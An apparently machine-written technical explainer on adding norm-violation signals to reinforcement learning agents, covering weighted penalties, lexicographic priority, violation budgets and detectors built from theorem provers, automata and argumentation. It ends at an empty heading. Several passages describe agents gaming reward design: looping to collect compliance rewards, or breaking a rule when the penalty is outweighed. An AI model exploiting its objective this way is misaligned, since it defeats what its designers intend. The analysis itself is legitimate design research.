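# Norm-violation signals in reinforcement learning, compared with strict priority orderings and constrained learning

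## Rewards, norms and three ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, driving systems and game-playing programs. The reward usually measures only the task, such as passengers delivered or points scored. Traffic law, courtesy and ethics influence the agent only if somebody includes them in the reward, so an agent that gets more reward by running red lights will learn to run them.

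One remedy is to add a *violation signal*, a second number that measures, separately from the task reward, whether or how much a step breaks the rules that apply to the agent. Designers combine the two numbers in different ways. Some subtract violations from reward at a fixed rate. Others put compliance first and use reward only to choose among the actions that remain. A third group, drawing on the theory of constrained control, caps the agent's average violations and maximises reward under that cap. These methods can produce three different behaviours from the same numbers.

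### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions $A(s)$ available in each state $s$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a self-driving taxi, a state might record the taxi's position, the local speed limit and whether a passenger is aboard. A *policy*, written $\pi$, assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action.

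The agent maximises reward over the whole run, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks them, so that the total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward sixty steps away counts for about 0.55 of its face value.

The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Given accurate Q-values, acting well is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest one. The hard part is learning them. The algorithm called Q-learning starts from rough estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

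$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. Suppose the taxi's estimate for driving on is 50, the step gives a reward of $-1$ for waiting time, and the best next action has an estimate of 80. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fresh estimate is $-1 + 79.2 = 78.2$, and the Q-value rises from 50 to 51.41. The agent does not need a table of transition probabilities for this update. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning avoids computing the expectations required by the related method of value iteration.

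In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment returns several rewards at every step, and the agent keeps a separate Q-function for each. The simplest version for norms has one Q-function for the task reward, $Q_R$, and one for the violation signal, $Q_V$. If every violation returns $-1$ and every step without a violation returns 0, then $-Q_V$ is the expected discounted number of future violations. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses one Q-function per norm, so that a single norm can be suspended later without relearning the rest.

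Discounting suits rewards better than violations, because it makes a distant but inevitable violation look smaller than it is. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, therefore advises setting $\gamma = 1$ for $Q_V$ in tasks that end. The "best next action" in both updates must be the one the agent would choose after weighing reward and violations together. Otherwise, $Q_R$ would include reward from actions the agent will reject.

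### Norms and their exceptions

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do. The agent can break a norm, unlike the constraints engineers usually deal with. For example, a car can drive past a no-entry sign but not through a wall. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan write that norms "define ideal rather than actual behaviour".

The notation comes from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. An *obligation* $\mathbf{O}(p \mid q)$ means that $p$ ought to hold whenever $q$ does. For example, a driver ought to stop at a red light. A *prohibition* $\mathbf{F}(p \mid q)$ is an obligation that $p$ not hold when $q$ does, so "do not exceed 50 kph in town" means "in town, stay at or below 50 kph".

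*Permissions* matter mainly as exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if it is safe. A car that turns right on red when it is safe has violated nothing. To reach that conclusion, a machine needs rules that a human driver takes for granted. It needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would have no bearing on the prohibition. It also needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. Alcaraz builds the same idea into the definition of a violation. An agent that does what a norm forbids fails to comply with it, but the failure is a violation only if no exception defeats the norm in that situation.

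An exception differs from a conflict between two duties, in which both duties apply. Neufeld describes a parent speeding to hospital with a dying child. The speed limit still applies, but a duty to hurry outranks it, and Neufeld sees no reason to punish the driver. However, if an agent's own earlier choices made it impossible to satisfy both norms, the designer may want to penalize every option so that the agent learns to avoid such situations.

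Some duties arise only after something has gone wrong. A driver ought not to hit a parked car, but a driver who has hit one ought to stop and leave contact details. The second rule is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic case in 1963, and *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) sets it out in four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. This situation is easy to picture but surprisingly hard to formalise consistently. Statutes contain the same structure. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites the provision for "notified bodies", the organisations that carry out conformity assessments under the Act. If such a body fails its obligations,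 the supervising authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The new duty in this case falls on a different party from the one at fault.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) criticizes standard deontic logic for sorting situations only into perfect and imperfect ones. If one driver hits a car and leaves a note, and another hits a car and speeds off, both are in imperfect situations. Preferring the first to the second requires degrees of badness. A violation signal can supply them because it is a number, such as 0 for a careful driver, 1 for one who stops after a collision and 2 for one who flees. This works only if the detector counts correctly. Neufeld concedes that the 2022 method does not, because once the agent has skipped its primary duty, the method assigns the same punishment whether or not the agent makes amends.

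### Recognising a violation and acting on it

Any such system has to determine whether a step broke a norm and what the agent should do with that information. The first task requires the norms, their exceptions, and a *labelling function*, the component that determines which relevant facts hold in a state ("on the road", "speed above 50"). The second concerns learning and choice. Neufeld, following earlier work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, calls the first task reward specification and the second ethical embedding.

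Research on societies of agents makes a similar distinction. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring behaviour from the institutional response to it. In the paper's architecture, some disobedient agents receive a sanction, but their disobedience is also recorded as a hint that the norm needs reform. Trolls receive the sanction but have no influence on the reform.

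The detector and the decision rule can be swapped independently, but the two questions are easy to confuse because published systems package one of each. Neufeld used a theorem prover to generate a single violation signal and fed it to two agents, one using a weighted penalty and the other a strict priority. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi Objective*, likewise took penalties from an external reasoning module and trained agents to minimise those first and pursue their other goals second. A strict priority can therefore use a learned estimate and does not require a hard-coded list of forbidden moves. Separating the two parts also helps to locate faults. If the designer forgot the right-turn exception, the signal is wrong whichever decision rule uses it. If the signal is right and the agent speeds anyway because speeding earns more reward, the fault lies in how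 the agent combines the signal with the reward.

### The three rules

The *weighted penalty* turns the two Q-values into one. In state $s$ the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$Q_R(s,a) + w\,Q_V(s,a), \qquad w > 0.$$

Since $Q_V$ is zero or negative, the second term can lower the score but never raise it. The *penalty weight* $w$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one violation. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that reward-based training can only install norms in this form, as penalties that enough reward can outweigh.

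The *strict priority* never adds the two values together. The agent first keeps the actions with the best violation value and then picks the most rewarding among them:

$$E(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q_V(s,a), \qquad \text{choose } a \in \arg\max_{a \in E(s)} Q_R(s,a).$$

Mathematicians call such an ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary works the same way: the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters tie. A policy whose expected discounted number of violations is as low as possible is *maximally compliant*, and the aim of strict priority is to find the most rewarding policy of that kind. (Alcaraz also offers a looser version with a tolerance margin, which keeps actions whose violation value is close to the best.)

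The *violation budget* applies to whole policies. It comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. Altman's problem had nothing to do with ethics: Routledge, the publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) states the problem in its usual form:

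$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected discounted cost. When each violation has a cost of 1, $d$ is the maximum expected discounted number of violations allowed. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limit a "budget". A policy that stays within the limit is feasible. If the designer sets $d$ too low, there may be no feasible policy.

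Some other combinations have obvious flaws. For example, one could multiply the reward by zero whenever the agent breaks a norm. Alcaraz points out that this would raise any negative reward to zero, so an agent facing a loss could avoid it by breaking a norm. Two violations would also be penalized no more than one.

### A taxi with four options

An example from Alcaraz shows how the rules can lead to different choices. A city taxi is about to pick up a customer nearby. The pick-up adds 100 to the reward, and each time step the customer waits subtracts 1. The taxi can stop on the road at once or drive to a nearby parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 kph. The speed limit is 50 kph. Taxis may normally stop on the road for passengers, but this exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby, so stopping counts as a violation. The Q-values are invented for illustration. The last two columns add each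 action's score under a weighted penalty, for two weights.

| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_V$ | Score at $w = 30$ | Score at $w = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 | 70 | 50 |
| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | −1 | 50 | 30 |

Strict priority first eliminates stopping and driving at 70 kph, because both have a violation value of −1 and the other two actions have 0. Of the remaining two, driving at 50 kph earns more, so the taxi does that. The reward of 100 for stopping doesn't affect the choice, and neither would a reward of 10,000.

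Under a weighted penalty, stopping on the road scores $100 - w$ and driving at 50 kph scores 60, so the taxi obeys the law only if $w$ exceeds 40. A weight between 20 and 40 deters speeding but not stopping, so a designer who tested the taxi only for speeding would miss the problem. At a weight of 25, for example, speeding scores 55, lawful driving 60 and stopping 75, so the taxi would stop.

The unit of the signal matters under this rule too. If the detector returned −5 per violation instead of −1, the critical weight would fall from 40 to 8. Strict priority would still select 50 kph, because multiplying every violation value by five does not change their order. Neufeld proves more generally that changing the size of a fixed penalty never changes which policies are maximally compliant.

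Suppose the taxi now has a budget of 0.5 expected violations. If it must commit to one action, it drives at 50 kph, because stopping uses up a whole violation. If it may randomise, it can get a higher expected reward. When it stops with probability $p$ and otherwise drives at 50 kph, the expected reward is $100p + 60(1-p) = 60 + 40p$ and the expected number of violations is $p$, so the budget requires $p \le 0.5$. The best policy is therefore to stop or drive at 50 kph with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of 80. Driving at 70 kph would also give 80, but with one certain violation rather than an expected 0.5.

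The figure of 0.5 is an average, since on any one pick-up the taxi either breaks the rule or keeps it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that when a constraint applies to an average, mixing a high-reward action that breaks it with a safe one can be strictly better than any single action, and that the best mix needs at most two actions. Mixing loses this advantage if the constraint has to hold at every step. Ordinary Q-learning yields policies that take one fixed action per state instead of randomising, so, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, it cannot solve constrained problems without modification.

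The calculations so far treat the table as a single decision, but a taxi makes many decisions in a working day, and the budget covers the whole run. Suppose the taxi faces two such pick-ups on different streets, with no discounting and still only 0.5 expected violations allowed in total. It can stop half the time on the first street and never on the second, for a total of 140, but it cannot stop half the time on both. Randomising on one street is enough here. More generally, according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), a problem with one constraint, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there. According to the same paper, the optimal policy generally depends on the starting state.

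The Q-values themselves also depend on the rule. Each is a forecast of everything that follows the action, which depends on how the taxi will weigh reward against violations at later junctions. A taxi trained under a budget would therefore generally learn different Q-values for these four actions than one trained under strict priority.

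## How a norm violation is detected and turned into a signal

The taxi example assumed its violation values, −1 for stopping on the road and 0 for driving at 50 kph. In a working system, some component must compute these values at every training step, often millions of times. Researchers have built such detectors from theorem provers, finite automata and models of argument. All three take the facts that the labelling function outputs, such as "at a red light" or "carrying ore", and produce a violation signal. How a detector derives the signal from these facts determines which norms a designer can express.

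### Proving that an action is forbidden

Neufeld's 2022 detector uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. A translator converts the current state's labels and the full list of norms into a theory in *defeasible deontic logic*. In a defeasible logic, a conclusion can hold by default but be withdrawn when there is evidence against it. For example, a bird is presumed to fly unless it is known to be a penguin. The prover, the open-source SPINdle, then lists everything that follows from the theory.

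The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule ($\rightarrow$) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule ($\Rightarrow$) holds unless something blocks it. A defeater ($\leadsto$) can block a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion by itself. Defeaters suit permissions because permission to turn right creates no duty to turn right. The subscript $C$ marks rules about what counts as what, and $O$ marks rules about what ought to be. If two rules conflict, the designer can state which one takes precedence.

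Neufeld's example of the right turn at a red light could be translated into such rules like this:

| Rule | Reading |
|---|---|
| $\textit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{proceed}$ | At a red light, one ought not to proceed. |
| $\mathbf{O}(\neg\textit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{straight}$ | Driving straight on counts as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding covers it. |
| $\mathbf{O}(\neg\textit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{right}$ | Turning right counts as proceeding too. |
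| $\textit{red}, \textit{safe} \leadsto_O \textit{right}$ | At a red light, one may turn right if it is safe. |
| $\Rightarrow_C \textit{safe}$ | By default, a turn is safe. |
| $\textit{near} \rightarrow_C \neg\textit{safe}$ | Moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. |

Suppose the light is red and nobody is nearby. The prover derives that proceeding is forbidden, and hence that driving straight on is forbidden. It would derive the same for turning right, but the turn is safe by default, so the permission to turn right applies and blocks that conclusion. If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's path, the strict rule overrides the default, the permission no longer applies, and turning right is forbidden.

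The *non-compliance function* turns the prover's answer into a number:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } Th(s,N) \vdash +\partial_O \neg a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $Th(s,N)$ is the theory built from state $s$ and the norms $N$. The expression after it means that the prover can derive, by default reasoning, an obligation not to do $a$. Any other negative number could replace −1. An action that the norms don't cover gets 0.

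Counts-as rules can form chains, so a designer can start from an abstract duty. In Neufeld's version of Pac-Man, the only duty is to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into the square of a frightened ghost counts as eating it. The prover derives a ban on particular moves from this chain. On a small grid with one ghost, an ordinary Q-learning agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game, while agents trained with the violation signal ate 0.142. Neufeld then added one norm, a permission to eat blue ghosts, and retrained. The new agents ate exactly as many ghosts per game as the agent with no norms, so the permission had removed the penalty.

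The 2022 test checks only whether the norms forbid the action itself, which works badly for duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows the problem in a game about a travelling merchant who carries wood and ore to market and sometimes meets bandits. A merchant under attack ought to negotiate. Suppose that unloading the goods and singing each count as negotiating. The older encoding turns each counts-as rule into a norm about the concrete action, so the duty to negotiate becomes both a duty to unload and a duty to sing. Because the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty forbids the other action, and the theory contains a conflict even though either action would fulfil the original duty.

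The 2024 version adds the chosen action to the facts and defines a violation as an obligation that the facts do not fulfil:

$$\mathit{viol}(s,a) = \{\neg l \mid Th \vdash +\partial_O\, l \ \text{ and } \ Th \vdash -\partial_C\, l\}.$$

$\neg l$ is a violation if the prover can show that $l$ is obligatory but cannot show that $l$ is the case. If the merchant sings, the prover derives that the merchant is negotiating, so the set of violations is empty. If the merchant fights, it is still obliged to negotiate, but the prover cannot derive that it is doing so, and the set contains a violation. The signal is −1 whenever the set is not empty. The size of the set is the number of violations, which helps when every available action violates a norm.

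Each call to the prover is fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the theory, but training requires a call at every step, and most calls repeat earlier ones. The result depends only on the action and the labels that appear in the norms, so Neufeld computes all the results in advance. The program runs the prover once for every action under every combination of relevant labels and stores the number of violations in a table called the *normative filter*. During training, the agent looks up the number in this table.

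In the merchant game, building the table took 484 milliseconds. Training for 500 episodes then took 3.34 milliseconds instead of 732.62, and training for 3,000 took 20.85 instead of 4,541.65. The average reduction was 99.54%, excluding the time to build the table. With that time included, the saving is about a third at 500 episodes and 89% at 3,000, so the table helps most in long training runs. The table's size is a more serious limit, because each additional label doubles it. With eight actions, ten relevant labels require 8,192 calls to the prover, and thirty require more than eight billion. Neufeld notes that a designer could skip combinations that never occur in any state.

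The prover's theory describes a single state and action, so it cannot express a duty that extends over time. If the merchant must reach the market before sunset, for example, no step breaks the norm until the sun sets. Whether the norm is broken at that point depends on where the merchant went earlier, which the labels of the current state may not record.

### Tracking a norm with an automaton

Temporal logic describes sequences of events. Linear temporal logic over finite traces is the version suited to tasks that end. A *trace* is the list of label sets that the agent passes through in one run. This logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later step, and $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ means that $q$ eventually holds and $p$ holds until then.

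Any formula of this kind can be turned into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. It reads the labels one step at a time, and its current state summarises everything about the past that matters to the formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses such automata to train agents. The name comes from the devices that limit droids' behaviour in the Star Wars films. One example is a robot waiter at a party that must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot's own state doesn't record who has already received what, so the robot would have to treat a guest who has been given a drink just like one who hasn't. The bolt therefore gives the robot the automaton's state as an extra input.

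Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the technique to norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. They write each norm as a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and attach a penalty to the formula. They also give the automaton the agent's action along with the labels, because many norms forbid an action regardless of its result.

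A prohibition gives the simplest case. Suppose the merchant must not extract wood from trees. The merchant complies if $\Box(\textit{at\_tree} \rightarrow \neg\textit{extract})$ holds, and the violation specification is the negation of that formula:

$$\Diamond(\textit{at\_tree} \land \textit{extract}).$$

Its automaton needs two states. It stays in the initial state until the agent extracts while at a tree, then moves to the final state and returns the penalty.

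The duty to reach the market before sunset has a deadline. It begins when the merchant is at home, and the merchant breaks it if the sun sets before any visit to the market:

$$\Diamond\big(\textit{at\_home} \land (\neg\textit{at\_market}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{sundown})\big).$$

This automaton needs a third state to record that the duty is pending. Its main transitions are as follows, with the penalty of 50 that Neufeld and colleagues used:

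| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | at home, sun up | Duty pending | 0 |
| Duty pending | elsewhere, sun up | Duty pending | 0 |
| Duty pending | at market, sun up | No duty | 0 |
| Duty pending | sundown | Violated | −50 |

The agent's state is now a pair such as (duty pending, square 14). The agent learns separate Q-values for this state and for (no duty, square 14), so it can hurry only when the duty is pending. In the experiment, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route that reached the market before sunset.

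An unmodified automaton cannot signal a second violation separately from the first. A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true, so the automaton never leaves its final state. The agent would then receive the penalty at every remaining step, whatever it did. In one game, the merchant must keep out of dangerous areas, but the only road leads through one. After that first violation, the merchant would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton to its initial state as soon as it signals a violation. With this reset, the merchant went through the first area and avoided the second.

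Duties to maintain a condition need a different reset. Suppose a driver must keep the headlights on from dusk until dawn and switches them off for a moment at midnight. Returning the automaton to its initial state would cancel the duty for the rest of the night, because dusk has already passed. Instead, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the duty continues and each further step without lights counts as another violation. A missed deadline counts only once, so a merchant who arrives just after sunset gets the same −50 as one who never arrives, unless the designer adds a second norm for late arrivals.

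The reset also limits how much added norms enlarge the agent's state. A prohibition's automaton always returns immediately to its only other state, so it doesn't enlarge the agent's state. A deadline like the merchant's has two lasting states, so ten such norms could multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. For more complicated formulas, according to De Giacomo and colleagues, the number of states in the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length $n$, like $2^{2^n}$.

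An exception to a norm can be implemented as a reward that cancels the penalty. Suppose the merchant may extract wood only if he has none. Neufeld and colleagues keep the penalty of 100 for extracting wood and add a second automaton that gives a reward of 100 when the merchant extracts wood with none in his inventory. The two amounts cancel for the first log, and only the penalty applies to the second. The trained merchant took exactly one log. The method is simple, but a designer who later changes the penalty must also change the reward. If the reward is larger than the penalty, the agent gets a net reward for using the exception.

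### Why the signal punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance

De Giacomo and colleagues rewarded agents for satisfying a formula. Neufeld and colleagues instead penalized violations, because rewarding compliance causes problems with conditional norms. An agent complies with "at a tree, do not extract wood" at every step it spends away from trees. If each such step earns a reward, the agent has an incentive to prolong the episode. In their experiments, agents did this and got stuck in cycles.

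They work through a small example with one dangerous area, one rock, one tree and a market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and delivering one earns 100. The norm forbids extracting wood, and the agent receives a payment $r$ for every step at which it has not just broken the norm. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Discounted task reward | Steps that earn $r$ |
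|---|---|---|
| Deliver only ore | $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10}$ | all 10 |
| Deliver ore and wood | $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10}$ | 9 of 10 |
| Stay and keep failing to escape | $-50\gamma^{15}$ | all 15 |

The merchant who stays gives up after fifteen failed attempts, takes a penalty of 50 for the damage, and has collected five more payments than the merchant who does the job properly. For the lawful policy to beat the one that takes wood, the payment must satisfy

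$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6,$$

which is 103.14 for $\gamma = 0.9$. For it to beat staying in the dangerous area, the payment must satisfy

$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)},$$

which is 59.99. No payment meets both conditions. Changing $\gamma$ might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the task.

If each violation instead incurs a penalty of $r$ and compliance earns no reward, the first condition stays the same and the second disappears. The lawful policy is then worth about 75 and staying put about −10, so any penalty above 103.14 works. Rewarding each compliant step with $r$ is equivalent to adding $r$ to the reward at every step and subtracting it for each violation. In episodes of fixed length, the reward added at every step raises the value of all policies equally, so it doesn't affect behaviour. It distorts behaviour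 only when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, as most agents with a task to finish can.

The 2019 experiments avoided the problem because their formulas described goals that an agent could complete, such as clearing the bricks in the game Breakout from left to right. During training, each episode ended once the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent could gain nothing by continuing. A standing norm is never completed in this way. De Giacomo and colleagues also let designers withhold the reward until the end of the episode, which would remove the incentive to collect it repeatedly. But under a standing norm, an agent that has broken the rule once would already have lost that reward, so further violations would carry no additional penalty.

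Specifying what violates a norm and attaching a penalty to it has a precedent in philosophy. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed reducing obligation to necessity, so that an act is obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brings a sanction.

### Settling by argument whether a norm applies

A law often has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Alcaraz represents them as arguments that different stakeholders might put forward. The method uses *abstract argumentation*, a theory introduced by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, which records only which arguments attack which, not their content. The *grounded extension* is the set of arguments found by accepting every argument that has no attackers, discarding everything the accepted arguments attack, and repeating until nothing changes. An argument defeated by an attacker can be accepted again if a third argument defeats that attacker,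 which is called *reinstatement*.

In Alcaraz's detector, the norm is one of the arguments. In the taxi example, the norm forbids stopping on the road, and the taxi company and the police each have a stakeholder model. The company's model contains the argument "the vehicle is a taxi", which attacks the norm as an exception to it, and the argument "not in service", which attacks that exception. The police model contains two other arguments that attack the exception, "there is parking nearby" and "this is a high-speed road".

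The component that evaluates these arguments, the judge, works in four steps:

1. For each stakeholder, it builds the arguments that the facts support.
2. It pools the arguments and the attacks between them.
3. It computes the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie.
4. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent fails to comply with it, and 0 otherwise.

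In Alcaraz's example, a taxi is standing on a city road at 16:23, during its shift, next to an almost empty car park. The labelling function outputs several facts, including that the vehicle is a taxi, that it has stopped, that it is on the road, that parking is at most 40 metres away and that at least ten spaces are free. From the last two facts, the police model builds the argument "there is parking nearby". Nothing attacks that argument, so the judge accepts it and discards the taxi exception. The norm then has no attackers left and the taxi has stopped, so the judge returns −1.

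Other facts change the result for the same stationary taxi:

| Situation | Arguments accepted besides the norm | Norm against stopping | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On duty, no parking nearby | taxi | defeated | 0 |
| On duty, parking nearby | parking nearby | reinstated | −1 |
| Off duty, no parking nearby | not in service | reinstated | −1 |
| On duty, on a high-speed road | high-speed road | reinstated | −1 |

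The judge checks each norm separately and adds up the results. In the original example, it also checks the speed limit. The company's model contributes the argument that there is no traffic, the police model contributes the counterargument that cities allow no exceptions, and the speed limit stays in force. A stationary taxi complies with it, so the total for the step remains −1.

The result depends heavily on how the designer defines each argument. For example, "Parking nearby" requires at least ten free spaces, so the same stop would be legal with nine. Unresolved conflicts also favour the agent. If two arguments attack each other and neither is ranked above the other, the judge leaves the norm out of the extension and reports no violation.

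The judge evaluates only the state that the action produced. Alcaraz says this simplifies the design because nobody has to write arguments such as "harm was unlikely". Q-learning already averages lucky and unlucky outcomes over many attempts. After training, the agent no longer needs the stakeholder models, so a company can remove them before deployment and keep its reasoning private. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting them after an accident so that investigators can check which norms applied at the time.

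A human operator can also override the judge and declare that a norm will or won't apply in the next state. The agent has to learn what the override means, so its state includes an extra entry, "on", "off" or "none", for each norm that people may override. An intruder could use overrides to switch norms off, so Alcaraz recommends not allowing them for sensitive norms.

### What each detector can express

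The three detectors differ most over time, exceptions and conflicts:

| | Theorem prover | Automata | Argumentation judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the verdict | one state and the action taken | the run so far, including actions | the state that the action produced |
| Exceptions | a permission blocks the prohibition | a refund cancels the penalty | an argument defeats the norm, and another can reinstate it |
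| Abstract terms such as "unsafe" | counts-as rules | the designer spells them out in labels | counts-as rules |
| Deadlines | only if a label records the relevant history | yes | only if a label records the relevant history |
| Two contradictory duties, neither ranked higher | no penalty | a penalty whatever the agent does | a penalty whatever the agent does |

The difference shown in the last row can affect what an agent learns. Suppose one norm requires an action, another forbids it, and nobody has said which takes precedence. The prover can derive neither duty, so the agent receives no penalty and has no reason to avoid the situation. With automata, each norm has its own formula, so the agent breaks one of them whatever it does and learns to avoid the situation if it can. The judge has the same effect as the automata because it considers one norm at a time, unless a stakeholder model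 contains an argument against one of the two norms.

The prover and the judge could handle the merchant's deadline if the labelling function reported "has visited the market today", but somebody would have to invent such a label for every norm that depends on the past. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this virtually impossible to do by hand except in very simple cases. The automaton produces the necessary memory directly from the formula. However, a temporal formula has no operator for "ought". *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld's 2023 doctoral dissertation from TU Wien, argues that temporal logic is too limited for reasoning about norms, though it also gives a method for deriving temporal formulas from certain sets of norms. Much of the legal reasoning in the automaton approach therefore happens before training, when a person decides what counts as a violation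 and writes the formula. The program does more of that reasoning when it uses the prover and the judge, and the designer can add an exception without rewriting the original norm.

### What the labelling function must supply

A norm can refer only to facts that the labelling function outputs. Alcaraz describes several ways to obtain these facts. The simplest is to test a measurement, such as labelling a car as speeding when its speed exceeds the limit. A small program can compute other facts, such as the number of nearby cars. For images, sound or text, another AI system, such as a classifier or a language model, can extract the facts, but this takes more computation and introduces errors. Alcaraz advises producing as many facts as possible and letting the stakeholder models select the relevant ones. This works for the judge but not for Neufeld's precomputed table, which doubles in size with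 every label that the norms use.

Automata read labels in sequence, so one missing label can affect many later steps. If the labelling function omits the label showing that the merchant was at home, the deadline never begins and the merchant can miss it without penalty. The prover and the judge evaluate each step separately, so an error in either affects only the steps at which it occurs.

De Giacomo and colleagues set out to prove that the agent does not need to observe the facts in the formula, as long as it observes the automaton's state. In their Breakout experiment, the agent received the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, while the bolt also received the status of every brick. The agent still learned to clear the bricks from left to right. But one step of the proof holds only if, given the agent's inputs, the automaton's state and the action, the hidden facts have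 no further influence on what happens next. A hidden fact violates that condition if it persists and determines whether the next move breaks a norm.

Neufeld found a similar problem in a larger Pac-Man maze, where the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The detector could tell the ghosts apart, but the agent trained with a weighted penalty could not, because its inputs gave only the number of ghosts nearby. It avoided both, eating 0.018 blue and 0.017 orange ghosts per game. The signal itself was correct. When Neufeld used the same prover to block forbidden moves during play, an ordinary Q-learning agent with the same inputs ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. Neufeld then retrained the penalised agent with a separate input for each colour, and it ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

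## The case for weighted penalties

Designers use a weighted penalty to give the agent a single objective. They fix a penalty weight $w$, then add the task reward $r$ and the weighted violation signal $wv$ at each step to get one number, $r + wv$. Q-learning, or any other algorithm that expects one reward, can learn from this number without modification.

This also lets one party set the norms and another build the agent. Mayoral-Macau's *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* contrasts this approach with the more common one of changing the agent's learning algorithm. Here the designer changes only the environment, meaning what the agent gains or loses by each action. A city could set penalties for self-driving taxis, for example, without redesigning each company's software. The companies would only have to include the penalties in training.

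Because the penalty enters the Q-values, the agent can plan around a norm. The merchant who had to reach the market before sunset chose a shorter route many steps before the deadline. A compliance filter, which removes forbidden actions at the moment of choice, would not have influenced the route until some action was actually forbidden. (A strict priority that uses a learned $Q_V$ can plan ahead too, so this argument works only against filters.)

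Designers can also tune the weight, raising it if the agent breaks too many norms and lowering it if the agent gives up too much of its task. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found many systems that use this design, adding a reward for ethics to those for goals such as profit or efficiency.

### Penalties chosen by hand

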